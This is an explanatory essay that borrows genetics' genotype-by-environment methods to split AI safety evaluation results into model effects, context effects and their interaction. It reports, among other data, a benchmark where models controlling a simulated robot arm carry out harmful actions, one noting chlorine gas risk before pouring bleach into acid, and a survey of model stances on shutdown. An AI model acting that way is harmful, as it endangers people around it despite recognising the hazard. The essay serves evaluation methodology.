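# Partitioning AI behavior into model effects, context effects and their interaction

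## The question and the basic ideas from genetics

An AI system's behavior depends on its model and on the setting where the model runs, including the instructions, the tools, the surrounding software and the person using it. Partitioning that behavior means estimating how much of the variation comes from the model, how much from the setting, and how much from the way a particular model responds to a particular setting. Geneticists have long faced the same problem with crops and livestock. A high yield may come from a good variety, a good field, or a variety that suits its field especially well, and geneticists developed experiments and statistical methods to distinguish these causes.

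*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a robotics benchmark published in November, shows why the separation matters for safety. It tested six current vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on eleven laboratory and household jobs where something in the scene made an innocent instruction harmful. For example, a user asks for a knife to be moved off the chopping board, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. In one setting the model read a description in a chat and said what an imagined robot should do. In another it controlled a simulated robot arm. In chat, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the harmful action in 2% of 110 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 25%. With the arm, DeepSeek's rate was 80% and Claude's 23%.

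So DeepSeek's model is safer in chat but far more dangerous on the robot. Which model is safer overall depends on how much of each kind of work the buyer's system will do. On these figures, Claude has the lower overall rate only when the robot arm accounts for more than about 28% of episodes.

The four rates, one for each model in each setting, average 32%. The model effect is how far a model's average behavior over the contexts studied departs from the average of all models studied. DeepSeek's average is about 9 points above the overall average, and Claude's is about 9 points below. The context effect is how far a context moves behavior on average over the models. The simulator is 19 points above the overall average, and chat is 19 points below. Adding DeepSeek's model effect and chat's context effect to the overall average gives a prediction of 22% for DeepSeek in chat, but the actual rate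 was 2%. The 20-point difference is the model-by-context interaction, which is larger here than either of the other effects.

All of these numbers depend on which models are tested. Alt's three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together rose by 65 points from chat to simulator, while the three closed models showed no measurable rise. A study of the closed models alone would have found no context effect worth reporting. Alt also cautions that eleven tasks is a small number, and that readers should treat differences between individual models as hypotheses.

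### Genotype, phenotype and environment

The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the words "genotype" and "phenotype" in 1909. Dietrich and DiMarco (2026) explain in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* that a genotype now describes an organism's hereditary material, chiefly its DNA, and a phenotype describes its characteristics, such as size, shape, metabolism and movement. The environment is whatever else acts on the organism, such as soil, food or temperature.

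Johannsen himself thought of the phenotype more statistically, as the center around which measurements clustered. He worked with the princess bean, which largely fertilizes itself, so a line bred from one plant stays nearly uniform genetically. Beans within a line still varied in length. A mixed population could have one smooth distribution of lengths even though it contained five lines, each with its own center.

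In an AI model, the trained weights correspond to the genotype. They are the numbers that training produces, and they stay the same while the model runs. The environment is everything that reaches the model at run time, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages), the user's messages, documents, images and tool results. The phenotype is the observed behavior. Johannsen's older sense of the term fits rather well, because a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and evaluations usually measure a rate over many runs.

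Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to the water flea *Daphnia*. When these animals detect chemicals released by predators, they grow a protective helmet and a tail spine. Genetically identical animals that never encounter the chemicals grow neither. A Transformer likewise combines fixed weights with whatever the prompt contains. In this comparison, learning from the prompt corresponds to plasticity, one genotype's capacity to develop differently in different surroundings, and updating the weights during training corresponds to evolution. Experiments with small Transformers supported much of the comparison. The models learned to rely on the prompt when the task kept changing during training and the prompts were reliable, and they mostly stored the answer in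 their weights when the task stayed constant. An image-classification task with perfectly reliable prompts was an exception. The models kept using the prompt even in a completely stable environment, where biologists would expect plasticity to fade because maintaining it uses resources.

Cloned plant lines are a much closer comparison for AI models than the human families and twins of the nature–nurture debate. Human parents provide the home as well as the genes, siblings share only part of their heredity, and nobody can raise many copies of one child in different homes. *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* (Saltz, Bell and colleagues, 2018) explains that clones and inbred lines let an experimenter place identical genotypes in every environment and compare them directly. In a wild population, the relevant genes sit on many different genetic backgrounds, which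 obscures the pattern.

Model weights are even better, because an evaluator can run the same file thousands of times, in any setting and in any order, and no run affects the next unless the setup carries something over. This makes it easy to use a crossed design, in which every model runs in every context. In Alt's benchmark, the ten episodes of a task start from an identical scene, so they differ only because of randomness in the model's output. With closed models, though, outsiders have to trust that the provider serves the same weights throughout.

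### Reaction norms

A model's reaction norm is the curve or list that gives its behavior in each context. The zoologist Richard Woltereck coined the German term, *Reaktionsnorm*, in a 1909 paper. Peirson's *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm* recounts how Woltereck took asexually reproducing lines of *Daphnia* from different ponds, raised them on varying amounts of food and plotted head height against nutrient level. While looking for evidence that selection on gradual variation could change a genetically uniform line, he noticed that each line had its own curve. He used *Reaktionsnorm* for the full range of forms a genotype could produce, and Johannsen readily equated the genotype with it.

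Biologists now mostly use the term more narrowly, for one trait across the environments in a given study. In 1985 Sara Via and Russell Lande modeled the norm as a separate trait value for each environment instead of a continuous curve. That form suits AI because contexts such as "chat" and "robot arm" have no natural spacing along an axis.

Alt's full experiment had six settings, starting with the chat about an imagined robot and ending with the simulator. In the four between them, the prompt casts the model as the robot, an image replaces the prose, the model writes a whole plan of robot commands, or the model issues commands one at a time from a text log of the scene. Each row below shows one model's reaction norm, as the percentage of episodes with a harmful action in each setting.

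| Model | Chat, imagined robot | Chat, as the robot | Image | Plan | Commands, text log | Commands, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 1 | 21 | 49 | 48 | 80 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 15 | 24 | 38 | 48 | 80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 39 | 59 | 60 | 83 | 90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 28 | 23 |

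Interaction can be seen on a plot with the contexts along the bottom, the unsafe-action rate up the side and one line per model. If two lines are parallel, changing the context changes both models' rates by the same amount. There is then no interaction, and the gap between the models in one context is also the gap in the other. The lines for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.2 are nearly parallel when an image replaces the prose, with Kimi's rate rising from 15% to 24% and Claude's from 11% to 21%.

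Lines can also diverge without crossing. Qwen3.8-27B has a higher rate than GPT-6.1 Sol in every setting, but the gap grows from 41 points in chat to 89 in the simulator. Testing only in chat would lead to the right choice of model but greatly understate how much that choice matters in the simulator.

The lines for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Fable 5.2 cross. DeepSeek has the lower harmful rate in both chat settings, the two tie when an image replaces the prose (23 harmful episodes out of 110 each), and DeepSeek has the higher rate from there on. Geneticists call this kind of rank-changing interaction a crossover. DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol also swap places between the two chat settings, but they never differ by more than three episodes in 110, which is too little to deserve attention.

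Saltz and colleagues count any non-parallel reaction norms as genotype-by-environment interaction. They also describe how two genotypes can have nearly the same reaction norm across the environments their population usually meets but differ sharply in a new one, which biologists call cryptic genetic variation. DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol show a similar pattern, with rates of 2% and 1% in the first chat setting and 80% and 1% in the simulator. This should worry safety evaluators, because more chat episodes of the same kind would not have revealed the difference.

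Crossing lines also undermine any general statement about how much of a trait is "genetic". A Memorial University teaching page, *Genes, Environment, & The Norm of Reaction*, compares two cattle breeds. On poor pasture, breed A always produces more milk fat than breed B, so a study there would conclude that the difference is mostly genetic. On a feedlot, both breeds improve and B moves slightly ahead, but output within each breed varies so much with the feed that a study would attribute most of the variation to the environment. Similarly, when a study partitions the variance in AI behavior, the share it assigns to the model holds only for the contexts in that study.

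### Where the model ends and the context begins

The rule that the weights are the model and everything else is context leaves some cases debatable. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) follows this rule closely, treating the weights as a core surrounded by layers of hardware, instructions and wider environment. It places quantization, the storage of weights at lower numerical precision, in the hardware layer. But a quantized model contains different numbers from the original, so another researcher could reasonably treat it as a separate model.

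A provider's default system prompt is the most consequential case. In an invented example, model A acts unsafely in 4% of runs with a safety prompt and 24% without one, and model B in 8% with it and 12% without. A's provider ships the prompt by default and B's does not. Two evaluators can both measure correctly and still disagree about which model is safer. One tests both products as shipped, compares 4% with 12%, and finds A safer. The other treats the prompt as context, tests both models with and without it, and finds B safer, with an average of 10% against A's 14%, along with a large context effect and an interaction.

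Published work has taken both approaches. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied twelve features of the environment across 23 language models and estimated how much each feature changed unsanctioned behavior. By contrast, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) pushed models toward or away from a trait such as risk aversion and then measured how far each had moved. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), recommends using system prompts to push the models. The prompted model is then what is measured, and it has its own trait level, so the prompt is in effect part of the genotype.

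A scaffold, the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or passes on outputs, can also be counted as part of either the model or the context. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats scaffolds as deployment configurations and compares each model with and without them, so it counts them as context. A company that buys a finished coding agent cannot swap the scaffold, so it makes sense for that company to treat the whole product as one unit. Alt checked how much the control software mattered by running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through two versions of it on an earlier form of the benchmark. The counts of unsafe episodes hardly differed (28 against 27 with the text log, 35 against 38 in the simulator), but this check covered only one model, and the software may matter more for others.

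Sampling temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Its influence counts as part of the model effect if every model runs at its provider's recommended temperature, and as a context effect if every model runs at several temperatures. Alt set it to 1.0 for all six models, which removes temperature as a variable but limits the results to that value. Alt included provider filters in the model effect by counting an answer that a safety filter blocked as a refusal by the model. Filters blocked Claude Fable 5.2's first answer in 32 of the single-turn episodes, 27 of them in a task that involves mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid. "Claude Fable 5.2" in the table therefore means the weights plus a filter, and the weights alone might do worse.

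Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the weights, so strictly speaking every fine-tuned variant is a new genotype. But a laboratory studying how one safety-training recipe affects ten base models would do better to treat the recipe as a condition and test each model with and without it. A behavior that at first depends on context can also become part of the model. Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which gave some of them an unusual wing pattern, and bred from those flies until the pattern appeared without the heat. Ku and colleagues saw a similar shift in one of their tasks, where models relied on the prompt early in training but gradually stored the answer in their weights. A developer who trains a system prompt's instructions into a model likewise turns a context effect into a model effect, perhaps without users noticing.

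Biologists have no natural border between genotype and environment either. As Dietrich and DiMarco relate, some count the genes of an animal's resident microbes as part of its genotype, and others include only microbes that come from the parents. Chemical marks on DNA raise the same problem. Many researchers work with "partial genotypes", the few genes that matter to their question. Letting the question set the border is probably right for AI as well. Someone choosing weights to build on would count prompt, scaffold and temperature as context, because all of these are still open, while someone choosing between finished products would count them as part of the model. A study is misleading if it compares one company's bundled product with another's bare weights and reports the difference as a model effect.

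### Propensity and capability

A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the difference a mathematical form. In the standard model of capability, the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so the task has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

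P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

with A chosen so that the curve peaks at 1 midway between the limits. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option is worth the most on average. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overly timid one takes the $10.

An agent can have a low rate of unsafe actions because it chooses well or because it often fails to do anything relevant. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate smartphones at 700 moments where the next tap mattered for safety. For example, if a user wants to download a song and the app requires a paid subscription, the safe action is to ask the user and the unsafe one is to pay. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant does no harm but gives no evidence of good judgment. AutoGLM 9B, a small model,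 acted unsafely in 9.5% of cases, slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4%. But AutoGLM did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases and took the safe action in only 19.0%, against 62.0% for Gemini. Among cases where the agent took a relevant action, AutoGLM chose safely 67% of the time and Gemini 86%. Both models are older than today's leading ones, but the problem is general and affects contexts as well as models. Useless actions became more common when the researchers removed the agents' view of the screen, so a change of setting can make a system look safer just by making it less capable.

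General reluctance affects the score similarly. GPT-6.1 Sol had very low rates in Alt's benchmark, but it also left about a fifth of the harmless control tasks undone when it issued commands step by step.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's jump from 2% to 80% looks more like a change in what the model tends to do than a failure to understand the scene. In 101 of its 141 unsafe episodes with step-by-step control, the model flagged the hazard in its visible output or reasoning before taking the harmful action. In one of these episodes, it noted that bleach and hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas and decided to mention this in its final report, but still went ahead with the pour.

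## How the variance is split and a heritability-like share computed

With two models and two contexts, subtracting averages from the four rates was enough to separate the model effects, the context effects and the interaction. The same method works for larger evaluations, but it also has to account for chance. A model that acts unsafely in 30% of runs on average may well do so in 24% of one batch of 50 runs and 36% of the next, so some of the apparent interaction is due to chance.

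### The two-way model

The standard model for a crossed design has five parts:

behavior in one run = overall mean + model effect + context effect + interaction + noise

There is one model effect for each model, one context effect for each context and one interaction value for each cell, meaning one model in one context. Noise takes a new value in every run. If the parts vary independently, their variances add up:

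total variance = V(model) + V(context) + V(interaction) + V(noise)

The four terms on the right are the variance components. Plant breeders use the same equation, with varieties in place of models and fields in place of contexts.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, applied it to language models with words as the contexts. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales such as arousal and morality, five times each. A model that gives higher ratings to everything shows a model effect, and a model that rates particular words unusually shows interaction. Interaction made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it suggests a gender. To check that this was more than noise, they generated artificial ratings with no interaction and repeated the analysis 100 times, and chance alone produced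 an interaction share below 0.033%.

### A worked example

The invented table below gives the percentage of runs with an unsafe action, from 50 runs in each cell.

| Model | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

The model effects are −10 points for A, 0 for B and +10 for C, and the effects of contexts 1, 2 and 3 are also −10, 0 and +10. Adding these effects to the overall mean of 30% gives the actual rate for A in every context and for every model in context 1. The interaction is the 10-point difference between the sum and the actual rate in each of the other four cells. For B, the sum is 30% in context 2 and 40% in context 3, but the actual rates are 20% and 50%. For C, the sums in the same contexts are 40% and 50%, but the actual rates are 50% and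 40%.

The quickest way to summarize the split is to square each effect and add up the squares over the nine cells. Six cells belong to models with an effect of +10 or −10 points, so the sum of squares for models is 6 × 100 = 600. The sum for contexts is also 600, and the sum for the four interaction cells is 400. The total is 1,600, so models account for 37.5% of the variation, contexts for 37.5% and interaction for 25%.

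Those percentages describe the nine rates correctly, but they overstate the influence of models and contexts. Each model's average comes from only three contexts, so it still contains some interaction and noise that more contexts would have averaged out. To remove these, statisticians first divide each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of values free to vary. The three model effects must add up to zero, so only two are free, and the same goes for the contexts. The interaction has 2 × 2 = 4 degrees of freedom. The resulting mean squares are 300 for models, 300 for contexts and 100 for the interaction.

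Purdue University's *Factorial Experiment with Random Effects*, a set of lecture notes, gives the value that each mean square should have on average when both factors are random samples. For rates from *a* models and *b* contexts with *n* runs per cell, these expected mean squares are:

- models: *b* × V(model) + V(interaction) + V(noise)/*n*
- contexts: *a* × V(context) + V(interaction) + V(noise)/*n*
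- interaction: V(interaction) + V(noise)/*n*

The first line includes all of the third, so subtracting the third from the first leaves only the model term. V(model) is (300 − 100)/3 = 66.7, and V(context) is also 66.7. The interaction component stays at the full 100 for now, making it the largest variance component even though the interaction had the smallest sum of squares. Gelman (2005) warns in *Analysis of variance* that a line with a higher sum of squares does not necessarily have a higher variance component.

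The choice of calculation can change the shares in real data too. In Alt's table of six models and six settings, ranging from chat to a simulated robot arm, models account for 57% of the sum of squares, settings for 21% and interaction for 22%. The shares computed from variance components are 55%, 17% and 28%, with noise still included in the interaction. Settings and interaction look about equally important in the first calculation, but interaction looks more important in the second.

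### Why evaluators need repeated runs

The interaction variance of 100 squared percentage points still includes sampling noise. If each run has a yes-or-no outcome and the rate is *p* percent, the variance of a single run is *p*(100 − *p*), or 2,100 for a rate of 30%. This variance averages 1,922 over the nine cells. A rate estimated from 50 runs has one fiftieth of the single-run variance, or about 38. So about 38 of the 100 is sampling noise and about 62 is real interaction, slightly less than the model component.

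With 10 runs per cell, the noise would have been 192. The observed value of 100 would have been smaller than chance alone should produce, so the estimate of the interaction would have been negative. Negative estimates often occur in practice. In Purdue University's example, three operators each measured the same 20 manufactured parts twice. The interaction mean square was 0.71 and the noise mean square was 0.99, which gives an interaction component of −0.14.

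A variance cannot be negative, so analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps the negative value while solving for the other components and changes it to zero only for reporting. According to Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, a reported zero means that the design cannot separate that source of variation from noise. The component may still be present. Gelman notes that fixing an uncertain variance at zero makes the remaining estimates look more precise than they are.

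An analysis with one run per cell cannot separate interaction from noise, because the data contain only their sum. Adding more factors does not help. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) covers an AI system's decisions on 1,000 complaints under every combination of 36 personas, two sets of rewrites and six orders of the options, with one run in each of the 432,000 cells. The interaction of all four factors still cannot be separated from the noise.

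The binomial formula *p*(100 − *p*) also assumes that the runs in a cell are independent and share one rate. But each cell in Alt's benchmark pools eleven tasks, some much more tempting than others. A full analysis would include terms for the tasks.

### Random samples and fixed lists

The analysis so far treats the three contexts as a random sample from many possible ones. Under Gelman's criterion, a factor is random if the conclusions should extend to new levels of it, and fixed if they concern only the levels in the data. A laboratory that wants to know how a model will behave in the thousands of settings where customers might use it has to treat its test contexts as a random sample. A company that will run the model in only three settings, and has tested it in all three, can treat context as fixed.

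Whether the contexts are treated as a sample or as the full list changes what counts as error. The three model averages in the worked example, 20%, 30% and 40%, have a variance of 100. Of this, 66.7 comes from the model component, 20.5 from interaction (62 divided among three contexts) and 12.8 from noise (1,922 divided among 150 runs). If the contexts are a sample, the 20.5 is error, because other contexts would have raised the averages of other models. If they are the full list, the 20.5 is a real difference between the models in the contexts that matter, and only the 12.8 is error.

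The significance test also depends on whether the contexts are a sample or a fixed list. If they are a sample, the test compares the mean square for models with the one for interaction. The ratio is 300/100 = 3, and if the models did not differ on average, chance would produce a ratio at least that high about 16% of the time. If the contexts are a fixed list, the test can compare models with noise alone. The ratio is then 300/38, or about 7.8, and chance would produce one at least that high less than 0.1% of the time. So the same nine rates are either weak or strong evidence that the models differ, depending on the test. When the models are random and the contexts fixed, some software, including SAS, still compares models with the interaction, and Purdue University notes that statisticians do not fully agree on which version to use.

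Models are usually treated as a fixed list, because a buyer compares particular products. They are treated as a sample when the question is how much language models in general differ, but a handful of models is hardly enough to answer that. Gelman gives the extreme case of two groups with plenty of data in each, where we can estimate the difference between those two accurately but learn little about any others. In his reply to commentators, *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, he adds that even with five groups, the variance of a wider population is inherently difficult to estimate.

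Estimates of variance and reliability can be very uncertain. In a tutorial with simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), three language models graded 120 pieces of writing, and the estimated variance in their severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *Safety Under Scaffolding* analyzed five models over four scaffolds and four benchmarks and estimated the reliability of an overall safety ranking at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anything from worthless to good.

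### One dataset, several figures

The model share is the model component divided by total variance. For a single response in the worked example, it is

66.7 / (66.7 + 66.7 + 61.6 + 1,922) = 3.2%.

C acts unsafely twice as often as A, even though the choice of model accounts for only a small share of the variance. The share is small because a single yes-or-no outcome is mostly unpredictable, even to someone who knows the exact rate in that cell. It is therefore a poor guide to which model to buy.

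For comparing models, the more useful figure is the generalizability coefficient, G. It gives the expected reliability, from 0 to 1, of differences between models after averaging over a number of sampled contexts:

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)/contexts + V(noise)/(contexts × runs per context)]

With one context and 50 runs, the denominator is 66.7 + 61.6 + 38.4, and G is 0.40. With three contexts, G is 0.67. The formula omits V(context) because a hard context raises every model's rate by the same amount, which doesn't change the differences between models. V(context) does matter for judging whether a model stays under a fixed limit, such as 5% unsafe actions, so a related measure, the absolute coefficient, adds V(context)/contexts to the denominator. In the example, this coefficient is 0.29 for one context and 0.55 for three.

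Several other names are in use for shares of variance, and they answer different questions.

| Figure for models | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eta-squared, from the nine rates | 600 / 1,600 | 37.5% |
| Eta-squared, from the 450 single responses | 30,000 / 945,000 | 3.2% |
| Model share of a single response | 66.7 / 2,117 | 3.2% |
| Repeatability of a 50-run rate in one context | 128.3 / 166.7 | 0.77 |
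| G, one sampled context | 66.7 / 166.7 | 0.40 |
| G, three sampled contexts | 66.7 / 100 | 0.67 |
| Reliability with the three contexts as a fixed list | 87.2 / 100 | 0.87 |

Eta-squared is the share of the sum of squares, without correction for noise or for the choice of contexts. The first two rows show that the drop from 37.5% to about 3% comes from switching from rates to single responses and has little to do with the formula. Anyone comparing two published shares should therefore first check whether both refer to the same unit.

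The model share is the counterpart of broad-sense heritability, the share of variance due to all genetic differences together. Plant breeders often compute this heritability for the average of several plots rather than for a single plot. *Row selection in remote sensing from four-row plots of maize and sorghum* divides the noise by the number of replicates, two for sorghum and three for maize, which makes the figure a reliability, like G. But the analysis treats each year separately, so a hybrid's particular response to that year's weather counts as part of the hybrid's own effect. The paper uses this broad-sense heritability as its estimate of repeatability, so the two terms overlap even within genetics.

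Repeatability is the share of variance that lies between individuals rather than between repeated measurements of the same individual. *Estimating Heritabilities and Genetic Correlations* computes it as heritability plus any other lasting difference between individuals, such as the permanent effects of where an animal grew up, and finds values from 0.36 to 0.95 for eight traits in a natural population. For AI models tested in a single context, the interaction is such a lasting difference, because it recurs every time someone repeats the test. In the worked example, repeating the 50-run test in the same context would give a reliability of 0.77, but the reliability for a new context is only 0.40. A laboratory that reruns its own benchmark and gets nearly the same ranking therefore hasn't shown that the ranking would hold in other contexts.

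Kishore's simulation has the same gap. Repeated runs with one prompt and one grading model agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but G for a single prompt and grading model was 0.74 once other prompts and grading models were allowed. Using five runs instead of one raised G only to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two grading models gave 0.88. This is because extra runs reduce only the noise term in the formula, while extra prompts and grading models also reduce the interaction term.

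Readers can check G by hand using Hung's variance components for real models. Five models answered questions about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, in five question formats, five times each. The formats serve as the contexts. On whether a model would keep human oversight, the components were 0.154 for the model, 0.047 for model-by-format interaction and 0.223 for noise, so G is 0.154 / (0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) = 0.89. For shutdown, the three components were 0.013, 0.090 and 0.295, and G was about 0.3. For the deletion of a model's weights, the model component was negative, so Hung set it and G to zero.

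More data of the wrong kind may leave G almost unchanged. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a score that is supposed to show how well a model's internal activations separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Differences among four small Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and G was 0.018 for a single prompt wording. An unlimited number of test items would raise G only to 0.021, but an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541, because the models differed so much in how they responded to the wording.

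As with the two cattle breeds, all these figures hold only for the conditions studied. Without context 3, the model component in the worked example rises from 66.7 to 150, and G for one context rises from 0.40 to 0.75. *Chiroptera Personality*, a guide to measuring personality in bats, notes that repeatability also depends on the animals sampled and can be high only if they differ enough. An evaluator could likewise raise the model share by adding one very unsafe model to the list.

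### What narrow-sense heritability would need

Broad-sense heritability covers every genetic difference, including effects that depend on combinations of genes. Narrow-sense heritability covers only additive variance, the part due to the average effects of single gene variants, which parents pass on predictably. Breeders use it to predict the result of selection. If it is 0.5 and the selected parents are 10 units above average, their offspring should be about 5 units above. An AI version would let a developer predict how much of a safe model's advantage would carry over to models built from it.

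To compute the heritability-like share, a researcher needs to know which models are related and how much related models should share. Researchers can partly meet the first requirement. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open models, and used the site's records to build family trees. Where records are missing, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) shows how to infer the tree from the probabilities that models assign to text, without access to their weights. The method works because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's fit to the parent's training examples.

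A theory of inheritance is harder to build for AI models. Each human parent passes on a random half of their genes, which determines how similar relatives should be. A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights, which a developer then changes on purpose. A merged model combines several parents' weights in proportions that someone chose. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, whereas copying with random mutations would produce the opposite. Developers apparently tend to make the same changes. That analysis compared recorded traits such as license, language and task, though, and behavior might follow a different pattern.

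*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out an explicit inheritance model and tests it on simple generators and on six generations of small language models descended from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The language models were judged on whether they solved tasks correctly, which is only distantly related to safety.

Hung's data include one pair of related models, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, which start from the same base weights and differ only in later training. Their preferences over the 15 outcomes correlated at just 0.05, while Llama's correlation with DeepSeek V4 Pro, with which it shares no weights, was 0.60. Later training might matter far more than shared base weights, but the low correlation could also come from noise in Hermes's profile, since Hermes gave usable answers to only 37% of the prompts. For now, any figure for the narrow-sense heritability of unsafe behavior would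 be a guess.

### Percentage points and odds

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose a change of context raises one model's unsafe-action rate from 1% to 2% and another's from 33% to 50%. In percentage points, the second increase is about 17 times the first, which is a large interaction. But the odds of an unsafe action (its probability divided by that of a safe one) roughly double for both models, from 1:99 to 2:98 for the first and from about 1:2 to 1:1 for the second. Measured by the ratio of the odds, there is hardly any interaction.

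Conversely, increases from 1% to 11% and from 40% to 50% are equal in percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 12 and the second by 1.5.

I would not call either scale the correct one in general, since they serve different purposes.

Percentage points reflect the amount of harm. Over a million runs, going from 1% to 2% adds 10,000 unsafe actions, and going from 33% to 50% adds 170,000. Odds are often better for testing whether a context affects two models in the same way, because a model that starts near 0% has little room to show a change in percentage points. The choice matters less in the worked example, where all rates lie between 10% and 50%. Converting the nine rates to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) lowers the interaction's share of the sum of squares from 25% to 21%.

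The model share also depends on the scale, so a published share needs its scale stated next to it. Analyses of yes-or-no outcomes in log-odds usually set the noise variance at π²/3 (about 3.29) instead of estimating it from the data. *Recurrence patterns and lifetime performance of parity 1 sows in breeding herds* does this to find how much of the variation in sows' return to mating depends on the herd. In the worked example, the model share is roughly 5% under this convention, compared with 3% when the outcome is measured in percentage points. *Model based heritability scores for high-throughput sequencing data* cautions that such a ratio is not straightforward to interpret as the genetic share of total variability when the statistical model is non-linear.

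### Splitting the variance of reaction norms

The two-way model leaves one matter of bookkeeping open, namely whether interaction belongs to the model or to the context. de Villemereuil and Chevin (2025), in *Partitioning the phenotypic and genetic variances of reaction norms*, assign it to the genotype. They start from the reaction norms and split the total variance into three parts:

total variance = average plasticity + genetic variance + residual

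Average plasticity is the variance of the average reaction norm, which shows how much the environment changes the trait when all genotypes are taken together. Genetic variance is the spread of the individual reaction norms around that average. The residual is whatever genotype and environment together cannot predict. The second step splits the genetic variance again:

genetic variance = environment-blind genetic variance + genetic variance in plasticity

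The environment-blind part is the variance of the genotypes' averages over all environments. A researcher who ignored the interaction would find only this part. The rest is the variance in plasticity, which is zero if all the reaction norms are parallel. For AI models, "context-blind" is the natural name for the first part.

In the worked example, the variance between models is 100 in context 1, 300 in context 2 and 100 in context 3. The average is 166.7, and subtracting 38.4 for noise leaves a genetic variance of 128.3. This is the sum of the model component and the interaction component.

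| Part | Variance | Share of the variance in underlying rates | Share of the variance in single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average plasticity | 66.7 | 34% | 3.2% |
| Context-blind genetic variance | 66.7 | 34% | 3.2% |
| Genetic variance in plasticity | 61.6 | 32% | 2.9% |
| Residual | 1,922 | – | 90.8% |

So the model's share of the variation in rates is 34% without the interaction and 66% with it. Both figures are defensible, because the first suits someone choosing one model for every context and the second suits someone who can choose a different model for each. De Villemereuil and Chevin point out that some earlier work counted the interaction on the environment's side, which here would give the context 66%.

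In one of their simulations, 20 genotypes had curved reaction norms over ten environments. Average plasticity made up 55% of the variance, genetic variance in plasticity 21% and environment-blind genetic variance about 9%. A context-blind figure, which averages each genotype over the environments, would have left out more than two thirds of the genetic variance.

The partition works whether the response is described by a continuous curve or a list of separate values, and the two give the same results when the curve has the right shape. A curve with the wrong shape misses part of the response, a risk that a list avoids. For example, a quadratic curve captured 89% of the average plasticity when the true response was S-shaped, but only 65% when it rose slowly to a peak and then fell steeply, as performance often does with temperature. The full method also separates additive from non-additive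 genetic variance, but de Villemereuil and Chevin provide a broad-sense version for clones, which suits models without a theory of inheritance. Both versions assume that genotypes and environments are uncorrelated, which a crossed design guarantees but data from ordinary deployment usually do not.

Curves have an advantage when researchers can place contexts along a scale, because they can show why models differ in plasticity. In the simulation with the steep fall, genotypes varied in the height and position of the peak. Position accounted for about 23% of the total additive genetic variance but about 53% of the part due to plasticity, since even a small sideways shift makes curves differ greatly where they are steep. Similarly, two AI models might both refuse under low pressure from a user and give in under high pressure, differing only in the pressure at which they switch. They would behave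 identically in tests at either end, but at pressures between their switching points one would still refuse while the other gave in.

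## When the order of models changes between contexts

Nonparallel reaction norms may spread apart and keep the models in the same order, or they may cross. Only a crossing can reverse a choice between two models, but both patterns can produce the same amount of model-by-context interaction.

Plant breeders make the same distinction. Iowa State University's *G x E* (2021), a textbook chapter, describes four patterns that Allard and Bradshaw identified for two varieties in two environments. In three, the same variety does better in both environments, even if the gap changes. In the fourth, the varieties' responses don't correlate, so their order can change.

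### Two tables with the same interaction

The invented table below gives the unsafe-action rates of three models in context 1 and two alternative results for context 2, in percent.

| Model | Context 1 | Context 2, wider spread | Context 2, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 40 |

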